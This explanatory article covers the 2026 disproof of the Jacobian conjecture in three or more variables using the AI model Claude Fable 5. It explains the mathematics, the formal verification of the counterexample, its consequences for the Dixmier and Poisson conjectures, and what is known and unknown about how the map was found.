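# What the Claude Fable 5 Disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture Shows about AI in Mathematical Research

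## The Jacobian conjecture and the announcement of July 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is a claim about when a rule made of polynomials can be reversed. It belongs to algebraic geometry, the study of polynomial equations and the shapes their solutions form. The Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus stated it for two variables in 1884, and the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it again in 1939. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables, a case that meets the conjecture's conditions but breaks its conclusion. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a large language model, which is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to reason and carry out tasks. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more variables but still open in two.

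Mathematicians checked the result within a day and immediately disagreed about how much it meant, partly because a machine that does one part of mathematical research well may do another badly. Research includes choosing a question, finding an answer, proving it, checking the proof, explaining why the answer holds and training future mathematicians.

### Polynomial maps and their inverses

A polynomial is an expression that uses only addition and multiplication of variables and numbers, such as x² + 3x or xy − 2y³. A polynomial map sends each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. On a line, where each point has one coordinate, f(x) = 2x + 3 is a polynomial map. Its inverse, g(y) = (y − 3)/2, sends every point back to where it started and is also a polynomial.

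The map f(x) = x² has no inverse on the whole real line, because 3 and −3 both go to 9, so knowing the output is 9 isn't enough to recover the input. Near x = 3 the map does have an inverse, since every number near 9 has exactly one square root near 3. Squaring is therefore locally invertible at 3 but not globally invertible. Its derivative, 2x, is zero at x = 0, where squaring folds the line back on itself.

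With two variables, the Jacobian determinant does the work of the derivative. For a map that sends (x, y) to (p, q) it is

∂p/∂x · ∂q/∂y − ∂p/∂y · ∂q/∂x

where ∂p/∂x is the rate at which p changes when x moves and y stays fixed, and likewise for the others. Its size is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks a tiny area around the point; a value of zero means that the map squashes the area flat. By the inverse function theorem of calculus, a map has a local inverse near every point where the determinant is not zero.

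Take the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It slides each horizontal line sideways by a distance y². The determinant is 1 · 1 − 2y · 0 = 1 at every point, and the inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v): one reads y off the second coordinate and subtracts its square from the first. Now follow that slide with a vertical one, which adds the square of the first coordinate to the second. The result is the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y + (x + y²)²), and its determinant is

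1 + 4y(x + y²) − 2y · 2(x + y²) = 1.

Everything except the 1 cancels, and undoing the two slides in reverse order inverts the map. The inverse would be harder to find from the expanded formula alone. Yang (2026), in *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution*, notes that the two-variable conjecture is equivalent to the claim that slides of this sort, combined with linear changes of coordinates, produce every polynomial map of the plane whose determinant is 1.

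### What the conjecture claims

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that a polynomial map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant always has a polynomial inverse. The map must have the same number of input and output coordinates, which are usually complex numbers. Every non-constant polynomial is zero somewhere in the complex numbers, so the determinant, which is itself a polynomial, must be constant if it is never zero. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, could therefore state the conjecture more simply, as the assertion that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

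The conjecture is easy to prove in one variable. If the derivative is a nonzero constant a, then the map is f(x) = ax + b, and its inverse is (y − b)/a. The map x³ + x is not a counterexample, even though its inverse on the real line is not a polynomial. Its derivative, 3x² + 1, is positive at every real number but zero at two complex numbers, so the map fails the conjecture's condition.

The reverse implication is easy to prove in any number of variables. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, the chain rule makes the product of their Jacobian determinants equal to 1, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 only if both are constants. Nobody could settle whether a nonzero constant determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse.

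A map that is not polynomial can have a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and still not be invertible. Jonsson, in *Some remarks on the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives the example of the map from (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ). Its determinant is eˣ · e⁻ˣ = 1 everywhere, but adding 2πi to a complex number x leaves eˣ unchanged, so the map sends infinitely many points to the same point. Any proof of the conjecture would therefore have had to use a property specific to polynomials.

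In 1962, Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht proved that if a polynomial map of complex space to itself is one-to-one, meaning that it never sends two different points to the same point, then it reaches every point and has a polynomial inverse. A polynomial map with constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same point is therefore enough to disprove the conjecture. Arno van den Essen of the University of Nijmegen, a leading specialist on the problem, compares the conjecture in *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* to Rolle's theorem from first-year calculus, by which a smooth function with equal values at two points has slope zero somewhere between them. He presents the conjecture as an attempt at a Rolle theorem in many variables, in which a polynomial map that sends two different points to the same point should have determinant zero somewhere.

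Stuart Wang proved the conjecture in 1980 for polynomials of degree two, where no term multiplies more than two variables together. The argument is short. Suppose the map sends two different points, a and b, to the same place. Along the straight line from a to b, each new coordinate is a quadratic function of the distance from a, with equal values at the two ends. Its graph is therefore a parabola or a flat line, and its slope is zero at the midpoint. Because all the slopes are zero at the same point, the determinant must be zero there, which contradicts the conjecture's assumption that it is never zero. The argument fails for cubics because their slopes can be zero at different points. Bass, Connell and Wright, and separately Yagzhev, showed that a proof for degree three in every number of variables would have proved the whole conjecture.

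### From Kraus to Smale's list

Until recently, mathematicians traced the problem to Keller. *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2025) describes finding an 1884 paper by Kraus through a database search for the old German word for Jacobian determinants. Kraus believed he had a proof, based on how the solutions of the two equations move as the target point varies. He showed correctly that two solutions at finite distance can never merge. But a solution can also go to infinity while the target approaches an ordinary point, and Kraus's argument for this case relied on a derivative that does not exist. According to Rodríguez Díaz, the behaviour of maps at infinity is still the main obstacle to geometric approaches to the problem.

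Accounts differ on how much of the conjecture came from Keller. Van den Essen and Yang both say Keller asked only about two variables and whole-number coefficients, while Melissa Lee of Monash University, in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, credits Keller with extending it to any number of dimensions.

The problem became better known when the Fields medalist Stephen Smale made it number 16 on his list of eighteen problems for the twenty-first century, which began as a lecture in June 1997. One of the criteria in Smale (1998) was a belief that a problem's solution, "partial results or even attempts at its solution" would probably matter greatly for mathematics.

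Many people tried to prove the conjecture. Lee names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, two well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, among those whose proofs contained subtle errors. In November 2004 Mel Hochster of the University of Michigan counted at least five incorrect proofs in print, in a notice announcing a new proof by Carolyn Dean for two variables. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, passed the notice on to an internet newsgroup. Hochster had spent about a hundred hours on every detail of Dean's proof and wrote, "It is correct." He had missed a hole, which Dean later found. Woit (2004), in *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture*, reported the announcement and then added an update about the hole.

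Working on the problem could also damage a career. Yitang Zhang, who later became famous for a theorem on the gaps between prime numbers, wrote his 1991 doctoral thesis on the conjecture. 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, reports on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that Zhang's supervisor had him build on a lemma, an auxiliary result, that later proved false. This invalidated his work, and by this account the failure was an important reason for his long trouble finding an academic job. The report cites only "public information", so its account of cause and effect deserves some caution.

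Besides Wang's theorem, mathematicians did prove the conjecture under various restrictions, and with computer assistance they confirmed it in two variables for all polynomials up to degree 100.

### Whether experts expected it to be true

Press coverage in July 2026 often suggested that mathematicians had believed the conjecture. In *The Jacobian conjecture falls to AI*, the blogger Grey Enlightenment repeated *New Scientist*'s headline that the solution "takes mathematicians by surprise" and its line that academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture true.

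Specialists had been more doubtful than that, at least about three or more variables. In 2004 Woit remarked in passing that for more than two variables "many people believe it is not even true". According to a 2015 book quoted on Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page, mathematicians widely believed the two-dimensional case but suspected that the conjecture was false in higher dimensions. Van den Essen had raised that possibility in 1997 in *To Believe Or Not To Believe*, which Lipton (2014), in *Progress On The Jacobian Conjecture*, called a favourite for its sceptical attitude. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh in 1998 and Edward Formanek in 2011 took similar positions. There was also a precedent in the Markus–Yamabe conjecture, a related claim about the long-run behaviour of such maps, which had recently been disproved in every dimension above two when van den Essen wrote his survey.

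In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, the mathematician and blogger John D. Cook (2026) describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture. Claude answered that they were divided, but also insisted that nobody had found a counterexample, two days after Alpöge posted one. Its answer is poor evidence of expert opinion. No one seems to have polled the field, but the written remarks of people who worked on the problem are fairly consistent in calling the conjecture probably true in two variables and doubtful in more. If the news of July 2026 surprised specialists, it was probably less because the conjecture was false than because of how short the counterexample was and where it came from. Lee quotes a Math Stack Exchange user who wrote in 2017 that "some smart undergraduate" might simply write down a formula that disproved the conjecture.

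### The announcement

On Sunday 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final between Spain and Argentina, Alpöge wrote on X, "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". He thanked "my close friend akhil" for asking about the problem and "my other close friend fable" for working during the match. The rest of the post gave a map in three variables that has constant Jacobian determinant −2 and sends three different points to the same point. The copy of the post in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) is dated 20 July, and some later papers use that date, presumably because of time zones.

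"Akhil" is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. Alpöge is also a trained mathematician. *Counterexample Machines* (Chavez Calva, 2026) reports that he has a doctorate from Princeton and is a former Junior Fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows. He worked for Anthropic, whose product he was crediting, and Smithsonian Magazine also lists him at Harvard.

The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's latest model, and Lee notes that the public had had access to it for only a few weeks. Alpöge's post contained the map but did not explain how he and the model had found it.

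People could check the answer without that account, and by Monday 20 July they had used ordinary algebra software to confirm that the determinant was constant and that distinct points had the same image. Others used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their check in the proof assistant Isabelle to that day and mention others in Lean, another proof assistant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the Lean check was complete before he woke up on Monday. A few reporters were more cautious. Wallstreetcn warned that without a paper or peer review the conjecture was still officially unsolved.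 That caution was reasonable given the problem's history, but a formula that anyone can test requires less waiting than a long proof. By Tuesday the post had more than 20 million views.

Mathew was thinking above all of junior mathematicians when he spoke of the "very rapid and very unsettling change" quoted in the headline of Roytburg's article for *Fortune*. Buzzard called it "a big day", and Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said that it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had yet played a significant role. Others were less impressed. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said that finding one counterexample is not nearly as big a deal as proving the conjecture would have been, and that the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", which are hard for people to check unaided. Cook objected to the idea that Claude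 had solved anything, and compared Claude to a piece of chalk in a mathematician's hand.

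## The counterexample, how it is checked and what it settles

Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A polynomial map disproves the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same point while its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Checking that the two points have the same image takes a few lines of arithmetic with fractions, and checking the determinant takes some algebra.

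### Three points with one image

Alpöge gave three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). At one of them, (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, which leaves A = z = −1/4, B = 0 and C = 0.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and y² is 9/4. Then

A = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

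C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), both x and y have changed sign, so xy and y² are the same as before. The calculation of A doesn't change, and every term of B and C changes sign:

A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0

C = −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0.

The map therefore has no inverse.

### The determinant

With three variables, the nine partial derivatives form a table with a row for each of A, B and C and a column for each of x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant is the sum of three products of these entries minus the sum of three others. Each product multiplies three entries, no two from the same row or column.

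Near the origin, terms that multiply several small numbers together are negligible, so A is roughly z, B is roughly y and C is roughly 2x. At the origin, the matrix therefore has only three nonzero entries, which are 1, 1 and 2. The determinant there is −2, the product of these entries with a minus sign because exchanging x and z turns space into its mirror image.

That calculation gives no information about the determinant at other points. Suppose the determinant had been x³ − x − 2. It would equal −2 wherever x is 0, 1 or −1, which includes the origin and all three colliding points, but it would be zero near x = 1.52, so the map would not meet the conjecture's condition. Testing a few more points makes such an accident less likely but does not rule it out. A, B and C have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14, and proving it constant by testing points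 on a cubical grid would require 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 points.

Symbolic expansion avoids this by keeping x, y and z as letters, writing the nine derivatives as polynomials, multiplying them out and collecting like terms. If everything cancels except −2, the determinant is −2 at every point, real or complex. Ordinary algebra software does this almost instantly. The Quantum Calculus blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives three lines of Mathematica code that define the map, compare its values at two of the points and compute the determinant.

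Tao counted 1,329 coefficients that have to cancel to zero and wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way. His count allows all three coordinates to have degree seven. With the actual degrees, 679 coefficients still have to cancel.

The algebra is also short enough to do by hand after a change of variables, which comes from Long (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Rank-Two Poisson Conjecture*, a paper dated two days after the announcement. Wherever x is not zero, put w = 1 + xy and t = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The map becomes

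A = (w + w² − tw³)/x²

B = (2 + 4w − 3tw²)/x

C = tx.

By the chain rule, the determinant is now a product of two simpler ones. The change from (x, y, z) to (x, w, t) has determinant −x³. The map from (x, w, t) to (A, B, C) has determinant 1/x³ times the sum of these three lines:

−3tw² − 2tw³ + 3t²w⁴

−8w − 8w² + 12tw² + 20tw³ − 12t²w⁴

2 + 8w + 8w² − 9tw² − 18tw³ + 9t²w⁴

Every term cancels except the 2, so the full determinant is −x³ · 2/x³ = −2 wherever x is not zero. Since the determinant is a polynomial and has no sudden jumps, it must also be −2 where x is zero. Long used the same formulas to prove that no fourth point goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

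### What the proof assistants checked

Ramos and colleagues cite two public repositories from 20 July, by D. Cureton and A. Harrison, both containing Lean proofs. Their own proof, written in Isabelle, is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection.

The Isabelle entry defines a polynomial as an expression built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and whole-number powers. It defines partial derivatives by the usual rules of calculus and proves that they agree with the derivatives of complex functions. It then proves that the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 at every point, that the three points are distinct and that they have the same image. Multiplying A by −1/2 makes the determinant 1, and the entry proves that the three points still have the same image, now (1/8, 0, 0).

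The entry defines an inverse as a polynomial map that undoes the original, whichever of the two is applied first, and Isabelle proves that Alpöge's map has none. This holds over the rational, real and complex numbers, and over any other field in which adding 1 to itself, however many times, never gives 0. Isabelle also proves that the example extends to every higher dimension. Ramos and colleagues say that they prove nothing about maps in two variables.

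Ramos and colleagues used AI to help construct the formal proof. Isabelle checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the AI help is no reason to doubt the result. A person still has to read the definitions, because if the entry had defined the determinant wrongly, Isabelle would have verified a correct theorem about something else. The definitions here take up only a few pages, and the calculation by hand gives the same answer.

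### Why nobody had to trust the model

A long proof can fail at any step, and even a specialist can miss the error, as happened with Carolyn Dean's 2004 proof. Most readers rely on the author and the referees for the steps they haven't checked themselves, so peer review matters so much for proofs, and readers are cautious about a proof from an unfamiliar source.

Readers had to take almost nothing in Alpöge's claim on trust. Language models are prone to producing plausible but false statements, but a false formula would have failed these tests within minutes. The map would be an equally good counterexample if Fable had guessed it or reached it by faulty reasoning. Alpöge's employment at the company that sells the model doesn't affect whether the result is true, but it does matter for any account of how he and the model found the map, because the formula is not evidence of how they found it.

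### Which dimensions are settled

The counterexample in three variables extends to four by adding a coordinate u that the map leaves unchanged, so that (x, y, z, u) goes to (A, B, C, u). The table of derivatives gains one row and one column, whose only nonzero entry is a 1 where they meet, so the determinant is still −2. The map still sends the three points to the same point if u is 0 for all of them. Repeating this step disproves the conjecture in every dimension above three.

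Higher dimensions also have counterexamples other than these padded maps. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of examples, found the day after Alpöge's post, and constructs others in four and five variables. No reversible polynomial change of coordinates turns Gao's examples into padded copies of Alpöge's or Gallagher's. They also send more points to the same place. A typical point has three preimages (points that the map sends to it) under Alpöge's map and twelve under one of Gao's five-variable maps. Gao shows that this number can be as large as one likes in every dimension above two. By contrast, the map in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) is Alpöge's map with the coordinates rescaled.

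Padding can extend the counterexample to more variables but not to fewer, because there is no general way to remove a variable and keep the determinant constant. The counterexample therefore doesn't settle the two-variable conjecture, which was still open in early December 2026. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui, late November 2026) still treats it as a conjecture. Any two-variable counterexample must have a much higher degree than Alpöge's map, which has degree seven. *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture* (Kanel-Belov and Fedorov, 2026) reports that a 2022 paper proved the two-variable case for degrees below 108, raising the previous bound of just over 100.

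This does not show that the two-variable conjecture is probably true. In the real plane, a weaker condition, that the determinant is never zero, does not guarantee that a polynomial map is one-to-one. In 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found a map that meets this condition, with a determinant that isn't constant, and is not one-to-one.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) proves that, for any fixed limit on the degrees, the conjecture holds for "sufficiently generic" maps, roughly those whose coefficients avoid certain special relations. This theorem gives little information about how common counterexamples are among the maps that meet the conjecture's condition. The generic maps in the proof have highest-degree terms that are all zero together only at the origin. Unless such a map has degree one, its Jacobian determinant cannot be constant, so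 it does not meet the condition.

### What follows for the Dixmier conjecture

In 1968 the French mathematician Jacques Dixmier posed a question about differential operators that others later extended to any number n of variables. The n-th Weyl algebra consists of the operations on polynomials in n variables that can be built from multiplying by a variable and differentiating with respect to a variable. The order of these operations matters. In one variable, multiplying a polynomial f by x and then differentiating gives f + xf′, while differentiating first gives only xf′. An endomorphism of the algebra replaces each basic operation with an operation in the algebra so that all relations of this kind still hold. The Dixmier conjecture is that every endomorphism is reversible.

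If the Dixmier conjecture holds for some n, then so does the Jacobian conjecture in n variables. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov give a short argument for n = 2 that works the same way for every n. It starts with a polynomial map whose coordinates are f₁, …, fₙ and whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. It then replaces multiplication by the i-th variable with multiplication by fᵢ, and differentiation with respect to the i-th variable with an operator δᵢ. This operator differentiates as if f₁, …, fₙ were the variables, so it turns fᵢ into 1 and the other coordinates into 0. Finding δᵢ involves dividing by the determinant, which is constant, so the coefficients of δᵢ are still polynomials and the replacement is an endomorphism.

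For the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), Mboya and colleagues find that δ₁ is ∂/∂x and δ₂ is ∂/∂y − 2y · ∂/∂x. Applying δ₂ to x + y² gives 2y − 2y = 0, and applying it to y gives 1, as required.

Suppose the replacement could be reversed. It never changes the highest number of times an operation differentiates, and the original variables involve no differentiation, so each variable would have to come from an operation that involves none. Each variable would therefore be a polynomial in f₁, …, fₙ, and these polynomials would form a polynomial inverse of the original map. Alpöge's map has no such inverse, so the Dixmier conjecture is false for n = 3, and the padded maps show that it is false for every larger n.

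The argument does not settle the Dixmier conjecture for n = 2, because the Jacobian conjecture in two variables is still open. A proof of the Dixmier conjecture for n = 2 would prove the two-variable Jacobian conjecture, but a counterexample would leave the Jacobian question open. In October Kanel-Belov and Fedorov wrote that nobody had announced such a counterexample. Dixmier originally asked about n = 1, and Alexander Zheglov announced a proof of that case in 2024. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov see "deep insights" in the proof, but they say they have not been able to understand it fully, and they list the case among the remaining questions. A proof of the Jacobian conjecture in two variables would also settle n = 1, since earlier work showed that the Jacobian conjecture in 2n variables implies the Dixmier conjecture for n. This implication cannot be used to prove the case n = 2, because the Jacobian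 conjecture in four variables is now known to be false.

### The Poisson conjecture and maps of low degree

The Poisson conjecture is a close relative of Dixmier's in which the variables come in pairs, like the positions and momenta of classical mechanics. Under the conjecture, every polynomial substitution that preserves the relations between the pairs, known as Poisson brackets, is reversible. With one pair, it is the same as the two-variable Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge's map gives a counterexample with three pairs almost immediately, and Long adapted the map to produce one with two pairs. Long's substitution replaces the variable x with x(2 − 3xq), where q is another of the four variables. It is not reversible, because a reversible substitution can't turn x, which has no proper factors, into a product of two non-constant polynomials.

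Long's example is relevant to the Dixmier conjecture for n = 2 because Poisson brackets are the classical counterpart of the relations in the Weyl algebra. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov proved that no endomorphism of the second Weyl algebra matches Long's map in arithmetic modulo large primes. This rules out one natural way of using the example to disprove the conjecture, but some other endomorphism could still be a counterexample.

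The disproof also implies that a counterexample of degree three exists, because a proof for degree three in every number of variables would have proved the whole conjecture. De Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, constructs one in 90 variables, in which each output coordinate is an input coordinate plus the cube of a linear expression. De Bondt also gives explicit counterexamples to the Vanishing Conjecture, a statement about repeated second derivatives that Wenhua Zhao had shown to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture when both are taken over all dimensions.

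## How the counterexample was found

Alpöge's only statements about the discovery in his post are that Mathew had asked about the conjecture and that Fable worked during the World Cup final. Nearly everything else written about how he and the model found the map is either inference from the formula or guesswork.

### The public record

The post places some of Fable's work during the match but gives no starting time. 李 wrote that a friend raised the question during the final, while Alpöge thanked Mathew for asking it but didn't say when he had. Alpöge didn't publish his prompt or Fable's answer, and outsiders don't know how many runs he tried, whether some of them failed, or whether Fable could use algebra software. He may have told the model to look for a counterexample in three variables, or he may have just passed on Mathew's question. He also didn't say whether he used the version of Fable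 that had been public since 9 June or one that only Anthropic's staff could use.

He did answer some people on X. According to 李, he wrote that the result might also affect the Dixmier and Poisson conjectures, and that he had announced the Jacobian result first because that conjecture is better known. Those answers don't explain how the map was found. He did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment, Roytburg reports. In September, Arno van den Essen wrote that it had been "not at all clear" how Alpöge found the example, and worked out his own route to it. No transcript or fuller account from Alpöge, Mathew or Anthropic seems to have appeared since.

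Even a transcript might leave gaps, because Anthropic hides Fable's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. SonOfLilit complains about this in a Hacker News post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*.

Some mathematicians who built on the map disclosed more than Alpöge did about their use of AI. Gao states that the paper's main idea and framework are the author's and that Fable assisted with the proofs and the writing. Tao notes at the end of his post that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. A similar sentence from Alpöge would clarify much about how the counterexample was found.

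The only first-hand account of the discovery is a one-sentence, jokey post by Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes the model. There is no particular reason to think it untrue, since he credited Fable when he could have taken the credit himself. But Anthropic benefits if readers assume that the model did nearly all the work, which is only one of several readings the post allows.

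Other people chose among those readings with little evidence. Roytburg wrote that an AI model had resolved the problem, while Smithsonian Magazine wrote that Alpöge found the map using Fable. *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Fable as producing the example almost casually. *The tool is not the author*, a blog post by poppastring, says that Alpöge steered the model towards promising regions and used it to check far more candidates than anyone could by hand, but it gives no source. This account is plausible, since Roytburg describes Alpöge as having spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem, but that doesn't tell us how much he steered the model.

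### The OpenAI replication

Within two days, a second AI system had produced essentially the same counterexample. 凤凰网 reports that Aaron Lou of OpenAI used an internal version of Codex, the company's coding agent, to derive it from scratch without web search. Codex also wrote out its strategy and a proof, so people could follow its reasoning, which they could not do with Fable's.

The derivation starts with factoring cubic polynomials and ends with a change of coordinates. A cubic with three different roots, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any one of the roots can go into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors together therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. This multiplication is a polynomial map, since each coefficient of the cubic is a sum of products of the factors' coefficients. Any derivation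 of this kind then has to restrict the pairs so that the map is locally invertible, and find three coordinates that describe the remaining pairs exactly, which makes the multiplication a map from three-dimensional space to itself. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) recounts that Andy Jiang had posted a geometric explanation of Alpöge's map a day after the announcement, also with the help of AI.

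Lou's run is weaker evidence because it came after the announcement, even though Codex could not look anything up. Until 19 July, anyone working on the conjecture had to decide whether to try to prove it or disprove it, and in how many variables. People looking for a counterexample did not know whether one existed, or whether the shortest one would fit in a social media post or run to thousands of terms. On 20 July, asking for a counterexample revealed that one existed, however Lou worded the request. Someone who knows that a counterexample exists also has a reason to restart a failed run, and a single success is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs failed.

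An experiment by SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, gives an idea of how much hindsight a prompt can contain. SonOfLilit showed the counterexample to one copy of Fable and asked it to write instructions for finding a counterexample without giving the answer away. A second copy, which had not seen the answer, then tried to follow them. The first copy removed details when the second succeeded too easily and added hints when it went astray. By the time the second copy eventually found a counterexample, the instructions told it to work in three variables, to look for a map that sends three points to one rather than two to one, and to build the map from two simpler ones whose determinants cancel. SonOfLilit doubted that Fable would succeed consistently from a short summary of these ideas. A mathematician who had thought of all three ideas before July would have been a long way towards the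 answer.

OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained the model on a formula less than two days old, so in Lou's run Codex was probably not reproducing it from its training data. Fable was evidently not the only system of its generation that could find the map. The run supports the claim that a model could derive a counterexample, and explain the derivation, when the person asking knew that one existed. That claim is narrower than 凤凰网's conclusion that AI now had true mathematical creativity.

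Fable may have had some of the same help. Specialists already suspected that the conjecture failed in three or more variables, so Alpöge could reasonably have asked for a counterexample from the start. Unlike Lou, he couldn't have known that one existed.

### How large the search was

Tao's coefficient count shows that checking every polynomial would be hard even for a machine, so Andrew Blumberg's explanation of the result can't be literally true. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but "not hard for machines". On this view, Fable succeeded by checking more polynomials than people have the patience to check.

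Tao judged such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", because its coefficients have to satisfy far more conditions than there are coefficients. A polynomial of degree d in three variables has as many coefficients as there are ways to choose three objects from d + 3, which is 120 for degree seven. The determinant of a map made of three such polynomials can have degree 3 × 6 = 18 and therefore 1,330 coefficients, and all of these except the constant term have to be zero. Tao compared these 1,329 conditions with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial, but the map has three polynomials, so 360 unknowns is the fairer figure. With the actual degrees of the three polynomials, there are 679 conditions and 239 unknowns.

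The arithmetic supports his claim. There are 3²³⁹, or about 10¹¹⁴, maps with these degrees whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Even a complete search would have missed Alpöge's map, because its coefficients run from −3 to 12.

All this is evidence against a blind search, but a search that used structure might still have found the map, because the 679 conditions are far from independent. For example, the maps that send (x, y, z) to (x + p, y, z), where p is any polynomial in y and z of degree seven or less, have determinant 1 whatever the 36 coefficients of p are. Comparing the number of conditions with the number of unknowns would suggest that these maps shouldn't exist either. They are easy to invert, so none of them is a counterexample, but they show that a map of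 the right form can satisfy hundreds of conditions at once.

Alpöge's map also has a scaling symmetry. If one halves x, doubles y and multiplies z by four, every term of A is multiplied by four, every term of B doubles and every term of C halves. For instance, A contains the terms z and 7xy³, and 7xy³ grows by a factor of ½ × 8 = 4, as z does. A map with this symmetry, the same degrees as Alpöge's and no power of z above the first can have only 16 terms, with seven in A, six in B and three in C. Alpöge's map uses all of them. The symmetry also restricts the determinant, which leaves at most 18 conditions to satisfy. A mathematician with algebra software could reasonably attack a system of that size, solving the equations in stages instead of guessing coefficients. Looking for solutions with a scaling symmetry is a common way to shrink a problem, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether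 Fable or Alpöge did so here.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, comes closer than Blumberg's remark. It suggests that the AI "seems to have combined" an intuition acquired in training with extensive computational search. The arithmetic supports the first half of this, because someone or something had to pick out a small family of maps before computation could help. But that choice could have come from Alpöge, and the search need not have been extensive. By September there was a derivation that needed no computer search.

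### Van den Essen's route by hand

Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he set out to understand how someone could have found the counterexample without AI. His rule was to make the simplest and most likely choice at every step.

He began with the third coordinate. On 20 July his former student Stefan Maubach remarked on the phone that the third coordinate of Alpöge's map is a "fake coordinate", meaning it could not belong to an invertible map. It factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), and a reversible substitution can't turn a single variable into a product. A map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and a coordinate that factors is therefore a counterexample, and there is no need to look for two points that it sends to the same point.

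The partial derivatives of the chosen coordinate must also never all be zero at the same point, since the determinant would be zero there. In two variables, the simplest polynomial that meets both requirements is x + x²y, which factors as x(1 + xy). It can't give a counterexample in two variables. Magnus proved in 1955 that a two-variable map with constant nonzero determinant is invertible if one of its coordinates has prime degree, and x + x²y has degree three. Van den Essen therefore added a term in z and took

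F₃ = x + x²y + x³z.

Lower powers of x in the new term don't help. If the term is xz, all three partial derivatives are zero where x = 0 and z = −1. If it is x²z, the polynomial is just x + x²y with y replaced by y + z.

He chose the other two coordinates to be linear in z, with F₁ = a + bz and F₂ = c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y. The determinant is then at most quadratic in z, so he could handle its three coefficients separately. The coefficients of z² and z have to be zero, and the term without z has to be a nonzero constant.

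The coefficient of z² depends only on b and d. By trying polynomials of low degree in x, he found that this coefficient is zero whenever b = u³ and d = xu², where u is any polynomial in x and y.

The coefficient of z then restricts u. Van den Essen took the simplest form he thought likely to work, u = 1 + λxy, where λ is an unknown number. The same coefficient gives an equation linking a and c, and he looked for solutions of the form a = y²p(u) and c = yq(u), where p and q are polynomials of degree at most two. The equation forces p to have no constant term and determines q once p and λ are known. That leaves three unknown numbers, λ and the two coefficients of p.

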